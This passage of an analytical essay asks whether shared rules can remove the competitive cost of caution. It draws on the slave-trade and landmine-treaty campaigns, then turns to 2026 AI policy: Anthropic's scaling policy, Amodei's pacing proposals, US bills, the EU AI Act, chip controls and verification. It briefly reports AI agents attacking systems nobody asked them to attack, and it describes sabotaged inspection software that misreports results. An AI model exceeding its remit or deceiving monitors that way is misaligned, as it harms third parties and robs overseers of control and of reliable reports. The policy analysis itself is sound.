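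Chinese authorities stepped up inspections, and by 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen back to about their earlier level. The scientists caught the violation without relying on self-reporting, although it took about five years and depended on monitoring stations downwind. The case also involved companies breaking a rule their government had accepted, which is easier to correct than a government's own decision to break it.

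### Britain and the Atlantic slave trade

In the nineteenth century Britain tried to impose a rule on states that did not want it. British ships had carried 52 percent of the enslaved people taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies produced 55 percent of the world's sugar, mostly with slave labor. In 1807 Parliament banned the slave trade for British subjects, and in 1833 it voted to free the slaves in its West Indian colonies. Abolitionists had expected other countries to follow quickly, but few did.

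Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, call Britain's campaign against the slave trade the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They estimate that it cost Britain about 1.8 percent of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867, and that some 5,000 people died. Warships, diplomacy and courts cost only 0.05 percent of income a year. Most of the cost was business that Britain gave up, including the slave trade and exports to its sugar colonies. The financial cost of Britain's own restraint was therefore far higher than the cost of enforcing restraint on others.

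This cost was also smaller than it may sound next to the growth rates used earlier, because it was a share of income. Losing 1.8 percent of its income every year for sixty years leaves a country about 1.8 percent poorer than it would have been, plus whatever the money would have earned if invested, while losing 1.8 points of growth every year over the same period leaves it at about a third of the size it would have been.

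Britain first tried to end the slave trade through treaties. Several states agreed in principle to stop trading, but most refused to let British warships search their vessels, which they regarded as an attack on their sovereignty. Slave traders switched to the flag of a country that still refused searches, often the United States. The trade carried about 525,000 people across the Atlantic per decade between 1811 and 1850.

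From the mid-1830s Britain acted more aggressively against the slave trade. It increased its patrols off West Africa from fewer than ten ships to about thirty. In 1839 Parliament authorized the navy to search Portuguese ships without Portugal's consent, and in 1845 it did the same for Brazilian ships. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbors and burned slave ships, and Brazil gave in within months. Cuba, then a Spanish colony, banned further slave imports in 1867. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80 percent of the Atlantic slave trade.

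Force worked mainly against weaker countries. Britain backed down when the United States objected to searches in 1841 and again in 1858, and in 1845 it had to suspend a search agreement with France. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* also describes a theoretical problem with any such campaign: if even one major power stays out, it gains on everyone who takes part. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* concludes that liberals should use force sparingly.

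### Did the campaign equalize conditions for sugar growers?

British planters could no longer buy enslaved workers from Africa, but for most of the period planters in Cuba and Brazil still could. In the 35 years after 1807, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled. Britain's share of world production fell from 55 percent in 1805 to 15 percent by 1850.

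Until 1846 Britain protected its planters in its own market by charging higher duties on foreign sugar, which cost British consumers about £5 million a year. The duties worked as a rough market-access rule, although they applied to all foreign sugar, however it was produced. When Parliament equalized them, demand for enslaved workers in Brazil and Cuba rose sharply. By the late 1840s West Africa was exporting more than 78,000 people a year, close to the highest level ever.

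The West Indian planters, who lost the most from British restraint, had no moral objection to slavery, but they supported aggressive action against foreign slave traders because it would raise their competitors' costs. By the time the ban on the slave trade bound those competitors too, in the 1850s and 1860s, the planters had already lost most of their market share. Even then, the ban equalized only the supply of new captives, since Brazil and Cuba kept slavery itself until the 1880s.

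Britain kept its policy for sixty years, though Bostrom's argument would lead one to expect a state in its position to give it up. Voters were part of the reason. Kaufmann and Pape explain that Protestants outside the Church of England, the core of the abolitionist movement, made up about a fifth of the electorate after 1832. That was more than the usual gap between the two main parties, so neither could safely ignore them. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes a study by Gwee and Tan of the votes in Parliament on whether to end the naval patrols, which found that members supported the patrols mainly out of moral conviction.

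Britain was also strong enough to persist. It had the world's strongest navy and a growing industrial economy, and sugar was only part of its wealth. A leading power can bear a values tax in one industry for a long time without losing its overall lead. A weaker country, or one bearing the tax in every industry, could not have borne it for as long.

### The landmine treaty

Governments have also tried proceeding without the major powers. In 1997 a group of smaller states and campaigners, tired of negotiations in which any country could block an agreement, wrote a treaty banning all anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or disturbs them. The United States, Russia and China never joined. The treaty included no trade restrictions against countries that stayed out.

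The Ottawa Treaty achieved a lot without the countries that stayed out. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, a total of more than 55 million mines. The number of countries with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. The ban also seems to have influenced some outsiders. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that for years the United States used the banned mines only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and made no new ones.

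The treaty's weak point was the border with Russia, which has used mines widely in its invasion of Ukraine. In the summer of 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave, citing the threat to their security. The three Baltic states left in December, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. By October Finland was preparing to restart domestic production of mines, according to *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (Newdick, 2026). *Finland's Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push* (Zaghloul, 2026) reports that the country plans to buy one million mines for €100 million, with production starting in 2028. Poland wants to be able to mine its borders within 48 hours of a threat, according to *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations* (Counter-IED Report).

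Before these exits the treaty looked close to universal. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) counted 166 countries inside it and 31 outside. But Russia was not a member, and for Finland that mattered more than the total. A ban on weapons protects a country only if it binds the neighbors who might attack it, so this one did not protect Finland. Portugal, which has no such neighbor, gives up much less by staying in.

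The treaty's withdrawal rules may also have encouraged countries to leave early. A withdrawal takes effect after six months, but not if the country is at war by then, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). A government that thinks it might need mines in a war therefore has to leave while it is still at peace. Ukraine, which was already fighting, tried to suspend the treaty, but the other members rejected this because the treaty doesn't allow it. Bostrom's point about states giving up policies in advance when those policies put them at a disadvantage fits the five withdrawals well, since none of those countries had been invaded.

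The penalty for leaving was mild. The remaining members expressed "regret" in the final report of their December 2025 meeting, and five of them complained that this wasn't strong enough. Some delegations denied that the military value of mines could outweigh the harm they do. If those delegations are right, the departing states gained little by leaving. But a treaty can't keep members who believe it puts them in danger, even if they are wrong.

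Most members have stayed. Lebanon has since joined, and 162 countries are still bound, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). More countries could still leave, because a mined border makes it easier for another government to argue that it needs mines too. The United States also loosened its policy in December 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth lifted the geographic limits on where American forces may use mines.

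### When is partial membership enough?

If staying outside slows a state's growth at least as much as joining would, the outsider doesn't gain on the members, and they can keep the rule indefinitely. For this to happen, members must control something the outsider can't easily replace, such as customers, technology or raw materials. CFC producers depended on trade in this way, but a large country that makes most of what it needs would not.

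If the outsider still has an advantage, members can tolerate it only for a limited time, which depends mostly on how large the advantage is. Suppose the outsider starts with 1 percent of the world's resources, and members expect to need thirty years to bring it in. If its resources grow 2 percentage points a year faster than theirs, it will have 1.8 percent by then, and the members will have lost very little by waiting. If they grow 20 points faster, it will have 80 percent. A partial treaty that is adequate at ordinary rates of growth could therefore fail within a generation if AI made growth much faster.

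Security is a separate condition, because a country can lose a war long before it loses much of its share of the world economy. Partial membership is enough only if members can defend themselves without the practice they have given up, perhaps with other weapons or through an alliance with a state that has kept the practice. All five countries that left the landmine treaty belong to NATO, whose strongest member never signed the treaty, and they still did not consider this protection enough. A rule that made military AI slower or weaker would probably face the same objection from any country with a hostile neighbor outside the rule.

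Whether a treaty will hold therefore depends much more on which states join than on how many. Twenty members might be enough if they included every state that could grow quickly or threaten the others, but even 190 might not be enough if one such state were missing. An AI treaty would need at least the United States and China. Both have large domestic markets and nuclear weapons, so neither trade restrictions nor force would work on them as they did on smaller countries, and each would have to want the rule for its own reasons.

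## How far do AI rules equalize the cost of caution today?

The United States and China might each have their own reasons to want an AI rule that required caution. Caution in AI development means slowing or limiting the work to make it safer, for example by testing a model for longer before release or waiting to train the next one. AI companies and governments now argue about caution more than any other value that puts those who hold it at a competitive disadvantage, so it is the best current test of whether a common rule can remove that disadvantage.

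Caution should be easier to equalize than most human-centered values. A growth maximizer gains nothing from its people's leisure, but it could lose everything it owns if an AI system escaped human control. Developers who agree on little else might therefore all want a rule requiring caution, just as Schelling's hockey players all preferred a league with helmets. Part of the cost of caution is an alignment tax, which better research can lower. If rules can't equalize the cost of caution, they will probably do no better with leisure or kindness. Success with caution would be weaker evidence about those values, because a maximizer has no stake in them.

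### Anthropic's pause pledge

In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, dropped its 2023 pledge to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to what it calls a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

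The 26 pottery firms had reasoned similarly. Anthropic now separates the safeguards it will adopt regardless of what others do from those it recommends for the whole industry. For example, security strong enough to stop a hostile government from stealing its most capable models is now only a recommendation.

An appendix to the policy contains promises that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.
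- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their level of protection, and will delay until it does.
- If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

Schelling suggested that people could sustain restraint if each person's choice depended on everyone else's, and the appendix is an attempt to arrange this. But it requires no delay in the situation that worries Anthropic most, in which a careless competitor is close behind. It also requires strong evidence about what happens inside other companies, which Anthropic can seldom get without their help. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, repeats this reasoning about competitors.

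Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, set out the case against the change. A pause would have been a credible warning and might have prompted governments to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable but justifies releasing the model anyway will not have that effect. Eleven other companies have adopted similar policies and may now weaken theirs. Some people have also lost trust in Anthropic because it let them believe the pledge was firm. If collective action is the problem, Anthropic should by its own logic push harder for regulation.

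The pledge was always less firm than it looked. The original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and a later version allowed this if a competitor was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Partly for this reason, Williams and Freund ultimately prefer the new policy to a promise that the company probably wouldn't have kept. They also welcome the new public risk reports, although Anthropic still largely evaluates itself.

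Their point about regulation became stronger in October, when Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the draft much weaker than a bill already in Congress and argues that it could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. If Hashim is right, Anthropic proposed a common rule that would require little, after citing the lack of such a rule as a reason for less caution.

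### Amodei's proposals

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called for a broader slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He says he changed his mind because AI is now speeding up AI research and because, that summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

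The essay proposes three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they could check whether it keeps its safety promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, with their governments' help because some such agreements are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance.

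Anthropic committed to the evaluators at once and asked governments to require them of its competitors, but it did not commit to the pace limits unilaterally. The plan relies on common rules for pace because a strict limit could greatly reduce a company's growth, while evaluators would reduce it little.

*'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with the call to slow down within a day. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to most of these companies, had disagreed two days earlier, and neither the US nor the Chinese government took up the idea.

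*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and a general power to pace development. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop its successors. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.

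Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Amodei explains that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and their models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

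### What does the delay achieve?

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay, so the company can use what they learn when training starts.

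Waiting periods have a larger effect. If Anthropic kept its 14-day wait throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, the model predicts that full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A 60-to-90-day wait for everyone would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These delays are medians from wide ranges.

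Amodei and Lifland can both be right about the six weeks, because Anthropic may lose customers by releasing a model six weeks late even if dangerous AI arrives at nearly the same time. The main justification for the delay therefore has to be the security and alignment work done during it. The delay also shows that some unilateral delays are still possible despite competition, which a strong reading of the February policy might seem to rule out. A different measure would gain months, but Anthropic adopted it for only 14 days and wants a law to extend it.

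In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks Anthropic is offering far too little. He compares it to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour when the only safe choice is to stop. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely dangerous AI, in which case six waits of 14 days would add 84 days. In Anthropic's defense, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that it is also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety, which is a recurring sacrifice.

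Lifland's larger disagreement concerns China. Lifland argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, and that America's lead is much shorter than that. If American companies halved their pace while Chinese companies continued at the original pace, a lead of 6 to 12 months would last one to two years. It would last longer if Chinese developers progress partly by copying American advances, because the slowdown would leave them less to copy.

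Others see more room for one country to act alone. The essay *America First* starts from the premise that only the United States can now build frontier models, the most advanced AI models, and considers whether it could therefore pace progress on its own. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that domestic regulation might be a good place to start, even though the group's main plan depends on an international agreement.

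### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the accord calls for. Companies should monitor their models for dangerous abilities and behavior, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee all of this.

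The accord covers only its signatories, and any of them could abandon it without a legal penalty. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". Compliance is fairly cheap because auditors and a committee cost little compared with training a frontier model, and the accord doesn't limit the pace of development. It may equalize what signatories spend on auditing, but most of what a company loses by being cautious comes from delay.

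The government has since put some pressure behind the accord. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. A company that depends on federal contracts or export licenses may not want to risk refusing. Two weeks before the accord, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups had argued in a letter to the Senate that voluntary commitments reach only as far as the companies allow, and asked for mandatory standards and independent audits.

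### Government access before release

An executive order in June 2026 created a framework for companies to give the US government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, considers the framework a sound basis for regulation but faults the order for leaving participation voluntary. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the order relies on broad executive discretion and avoids the ordinary rulemaking process.

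Officials soon used that kind of discretion. Hendrix (2026) explains in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* that in mid-June the government ordered Anthropic to halt foreign use of its Mythos and Fable models. Parekh describes the company's best models as off the market for twenty days, after which the government also restricted access to OpenAI's. During those twenty days, a safety measure imposed a cost on one company while its competitors went on selling, the kind of relative cost that a common rule should prevent.

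Later releases may have faced more equal treatment, but outsiders can't tell. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system and notes that the administration has not published the framework, so it is unclear which models it covers. A cautious company therefore can't check whether its competitors face the same requirements. American developers can hardly avoid restrictions by selling abroad instead, because export controls specifically target foreign customers. But those controls do little to restrict a Chinese company that releases its own model.

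### State law and the bills in Congress

Since January 2026, a binding California law has required large AI developers to publish their safety policies, follow them and report serious incidents. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in that much in about ten minutes, so publicity may deter it more than the fine does.

Congress had three serious bills before it as of December 4, and had passed none of them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in what they would demand:

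| Bill | Who would test models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Meet federal safety standards and, if ordered, limits on the pace of development |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Get approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organizations | Undergo evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards |

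The SAFE AI Act would come closest to equalizing the cost of caution. The regulator could limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities and require them to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". A growth maximizer would then have to pay for some of the review that a human-centered owner already pays for, provided the inspectors could tell real oversight from routine sign-off. The inspectors would work inside the company, so they would have a better chance of telling the difference than an outside auditor who sees only its records.

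Hashim and colleagues consider timing the bill's biggest problem. Emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months, which is longer than the lead over China that Amodei describes. The bill also has only one Republican supporter.

The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, set requirements that varied with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). This would ease the burden of fixed costs on small companies, but one that grew quickly could do a lot of research before the heavier duties applied.

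Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Stricter state rules can bind a cautious company's competitors more tightly, but they can also differ from state to state, and each extra set of forms takes a careful company more work than a careless one.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has the widest reach of these laws. It applies to any company that puts an AI model or system on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and in some cases to foreign systems whose output people use in the EU. A developer can avoid the Act only by giving up that business.

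Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to document them and adopt a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the most powerful models also have to assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations belongs in this group. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

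The Act's preamble repeats the argument for a common rule almost word for word when it explains why the copyright duty applies wherever the training took place. The aim is to keep a "level playing field" on which nobody gains an advantage in the EU by following lower standards elsewhere.

A different part of the Act requires human oversight of high-risk uses such as hiring, lending and policing. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee and override them, and organizations that use them must assign competent people to do so. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay, saying that the necessary technical standards were late, and in May 2026 Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The part of the law closest to a human-centered owner's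 review therefore does not bind anyone yet, and companies that hired reviewers early are paying for oversight that their competitors can postpone.

The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. A developer would have few duties under European law for its best model if it kept that model private and used it to build the next one. Amodei's waiting period is meant to slow this use of AI.

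Most leading developers have accepted the Act's demands so far. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the voluntary code that the EU offers as a way to show compliance. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to obey the Act, but it must show compliance in some other way. The signatories' willingness to sign suggests that the present duties cost them much less than losing European customers would.

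### Do developers move to lighter jurisdictions?

AI companies have sometimes warned that strict rules would force them to leave a market. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. OpenAI has since opened several offices there.

Companies have more often withheld products. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back its new AI features from EU customers, citing the EU's competition rules for large platforms, and it released most of them the following spring. In July 2024 Meta withheld a model that could process images, blaming the unpredictability of European regulation. Neither company moved its development, but both gave up some European business for a time, so the rules did cost them something. Those rules were mainly competition and privacy law,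 so these cases are weak evidence about the AI Act.

Manus, a startup founded by Chinese engineers, is a clearer case of relocation. In 2025 it moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore, apparently for easier access to American investors and technology, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. China's commerce ministry then opened an investigation into the sale. A small company can evidently change countries within months, but the country it left may still claim authority over its technology.

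Where a developer trains a model matters when the law covers training itself. In 2025 Getty Images dropped a central claim in its London lawsuit against Stability AI, that the company had infringed copyright by training on Getty's photographs, because Getty lacked evidence that the training had happened in Britain. Stability may have chosen the location for other reasons, but the case shows how a law that covers only local training can fail to protect people at home. The preamble to the EU's Act is meant to close that gap.

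Companies do respond to rules about data centers' buildings, power and chips. Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 because of their energy use and did not resume until 2022. Much of the construction went to Johor, across the border in Malaysia, which became one of the region's main data-center hubs. xAI powered its second data center in Memphis partly with gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi, where officials at first let it run them without air-pollution permits. Since the United States restricted chip exports to China, Chinese companies have rented computing power in Southeast Asia to train their models.

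None of these moves would have freed a company from a rule that applied to the developer or to its sales. An American company that trains a model in Abu Dhabi, where OpenAI and its partners are building a very large data center, remains subject to American law and still has to meet European rules to sell in Europe. Abu Dhabi attracts such projects with energy and capital, but the builders still need the U.S. government's permission to import the chips.

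### Is lighter regulation an advantage at all?

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri disputes the premise behind these warnings in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Abiri argues that governments give up safety rules to gain a lead in AI, but the lead doesn't last. The gap in performance between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. Abiri adds that clear rules can speed up innovation by reducing uncertainty, that investment often flows to regulated markets, and that removing safeguards makes every country less secure, including the one that removes them.

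The point about uncertainty is consistent with the withheld products, since Meta complained about unpredictable rules. The point about investment is harder to assess, because California's engineers, for example, would attract investors under almost any law. Even when the gap in test scores is small, the gap in what companies can build can be larger. Still, Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead supports Abiri's claim that leads in AI are short.

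If competitors can catch up within months, a developer that abandons caution gains only a brief advantage, as Abiri argues. But a developer that stays cautious alone may also fall behind within months. Abiri's argument is therefore a better reason for governments to keep a common rule than for one company to be cautious without one.

### Open models

An *open-weight* model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run and modify it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. A government can still regulate the model's users, but it can't recall the copies. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the US federal government only a narrow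 path to regulating such models.

Open models limit how much caution a national rule can impose on those who merely use AI. Suppose the best open model is nine months behind the best American one, and a new rule delays American releases by three months. A growth maximizer that wants the strongest available AI will still buy the American model. If the rule delayed releases by a year, the maximizer could download a better open model from a country without the rule, and only owners who agreed with the purpose of the delay would keep waiting.

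### Chips as a point of control

Advanced chips are much easier to control than model weights. A few companies design them, a single Taiwanese company makes most of them, and training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips or more. Anthropic attributes the democracies' large lead in computing power to innovation and American export controls. These controls slow an outsider's growth whether or not it agrees to any rule, so they reduce its advantage over developers who choose to be careful.

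Smuggling weakens export controls on AI chips. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. That many chips would have been enough for one of the largest training centers of the time. In December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that may have reached China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang claimed he had not known of any such diversion, according to Hashim and colleagues.

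The controls also depend on politics. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a chip more powerful than those previously allowed, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports three bills to tighten chip controls. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would require exported chips to have a way to confirm their location, so that officials could notice when a shipment was diverted.

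### Talks with China

Since 2023 China has required providers of generative AI to the public to follow content rules, and many must pass a security assessment and register before release. But these rules mostly don't cover a company's internal research, and much of their purpose is political control. They therefore burden Chinese developers without equalizing the cost of the kind of caution Amodei is concerned with.

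Formal talks between the United States and China have produced little restraint so far. Officials held the first government meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, during a Chinese state visit, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline could help contain an accident, but it doesn't oblige either country to slow down.

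Experts in both countries describe the same obstacle. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai discusses a proposed pause that would take effect only if well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped together and others could verify it. The proposal sets these conditions because a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer. The Toda Peace Institute argues that coordination among democracies is not enough, and proposes a United Nations process on verification that would give a central role to the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks. This process would include more countries than Amodei's plan, though only a few of them could train a frontier model.

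### Could anyone verify an agreement?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance without exposing each country's secrets. Some use security features built into chips, others use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and the rest rely on people, for example through whistleblower programs. If a government evaded one method, another might still catch it. But some of the technology still has to be built or thoroughly tested, and Baker and colleagues warn that it would need safeguards against abuse.

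Some limits on AI are easier to verify than others. Amodei would let governments block a model that had become more capable without matching improvements in safety. Inspectors would have to judge whether a company's safety case was good enough, and each government might judge its own companies leniently. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research. Inspectors could check this partly by counting chips and recording their use, which requires less judgment.

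A cap on chips could slow some developers more than others. Limiting each company to the same number of chips would slow the largest companies most, while cutting each company's chips by the same percentage would leave their relative computing power unchanged. Companies with more efficient methods could do more with the chips they were allowed. As methods improved, the same number of chips would support faster progress, so governments would have to keep lowering the cap to keep progress at the same pace.

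Evaluators embedded in AI companies could check what counting chips can't show, such as whether a company uses a new model for research during a waiting period. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and American companies might accept them from an American regulator. China would have more reason to fear that foreign evaluators were spies, and the United States would fear the same of Chinese evaluators. Both countries could more easily accept monitoring that reveals only a few agreed facts, such as how many chips a data center is using for training, but it could not confirm that human review took place.

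## What would it take to bind those who reject the rule?

Monitoring helps countries trust an agreement they already want, but it does not bind a competitor that wants no agreement. The others would have to pay that competitor, force it to comply, or defend themselves against it, each of which is harder than signing a treaty with a willing partner.

### Races that everyone would like to end

Carlsmith separates contests that every participant would like to limit from contests in which somebody wants no limit. A race to settle space is an example of the first kind. Each party burns huge amounts of resources hurrying to claim as many galaxies as it can. All of them would rather go slower and save those resources, so a limit that everyone obeyed would leave each of them better off. Even a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would agree to the limit, because it can't make paperclips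 from resources it has already burned. An arms race can work the same way if both countries would prefer smaller arsenals and more money for other things.

Suppose one competitor values growth or consumption for its own sake. If burning most of a galaxy would get its ships to the next one 1 percent faster, it would always do so, though the paperclip maker would not. A limit would deprive this competitor of what it wants. If it also enjoys building weapons, it has no reason to end an arms race. Schelling's hockey players could solve their problem with a vote, but here the others have nothing to offer that this competitor would prefer to racing.

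Setting an example doesn't help either. People sometimes hold back in the hope that others will too, but Carlsmith points out that this is pointless when a competitor's conduct doesn't depend on theirs.

### Where firms and states fall

Most ordinary firms are fairly easy to bring under a common rule. Their owners want money to spend, their managers don't want to go to prison, and both may accept a cost that their competitors also have to bear. A government can also bind firms that object.

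States are harder to bind because no government has authority over them. Most want security and comfort for their people as well as growth, so they can often gain from a shared limit on weapons or pollution. But a state will reject a limit that it thinks would leave it vulnerable, as Finland did with the landmine treaty, even if it doesn't want to outgrow other states.

A pure growth maximizer would be the hardest to bind. A member of Carlsmith's audience observed that none exists yet, and that the first ones will probably be only partial maximizers. Carlsmith replied that competition still pushes in that direction, because those who come to value power or speed for its own sake may gain an advantage. A company could behave much like a maximizer even if nobody in it had such values, for example if its investors replaced every chief executive who accepted slower growth.

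Consent also depends on what the rule covers. A growth maximizer might sign a treaty against AI that could escape human control and still reject one on working hours. Rodrik (2021) makes a similar distinction in international economic policy, favoring global rules for shared resources such as the climate and for policies that benefit one country by harming its neighbors. For policies that mainly hurt the country itself, or that serve legitimate aims at home, Rodrik considers the case for global rules very weak and warns that they could backfire. By this standard, a global rule against uncontrollable AI would probably be justified and one on leisure probably would not, even though countries with long holidays might fall behind without it.

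### Paying or threatening a maximizer

A growth maximizer would accept payment, but only in resources, which are what the two sides are competing for. Suppose a maximizer grows at 10 percent a year, with 2 of those points coming from a cruel method, and a human-centered owner of the same size grows at 7 percent. The owner pays the maximizer to stop using the method, giving it enough to replace the lost growth. The maximizer still grows at 10 percent, but the owner's growth falls to 5 percent. The payment ends the cruelty but widens the gap from 3 points to 5.

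Threats could be less destructive than fighting. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi draws on the political scientist James Fearon's account of war as a failure to bargain. Fighting destroys things that both sides want, so sides that agree on who would probably win should both prefer a settlement that reflects those odds. A maximizer that a group of states could almost certainly defeat should therefore accept any terms better than defeat.

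The settlement might not last, though, because a side that gains strength under it can make new demands later. A maximizer that keeps growing faster than its neighbors will eventually be able to do so. And a competitor that likes building weapons, as in Carlsmith's example, loses less by fighting than Fearon assumes.

Assadi describes some ways to make promises more credible. Each side could put a large sum in escrow and forfeit it by breaking the agreement, or the two sides could jointly build machines to enforce it. But one side might sabotage such a machine. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write nuclear disarmament inspection software that looked honest to expert readers but secretly misreported results. The winning program could register an object with very little fissile material as a real weapon, so a country could get credit for dismantling warheads it had kept.

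### What imposed limits would involve

Carlsmith sees two ways to deal with a competitor that accepts no bargain. Others can prevent it from coming into existence or keep it from growing strong enough to matter. That might mean banning the creation of AI with such values, or enforcing limits on space settlement, reproduction, economic growth, new technology and military power. He compares this to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

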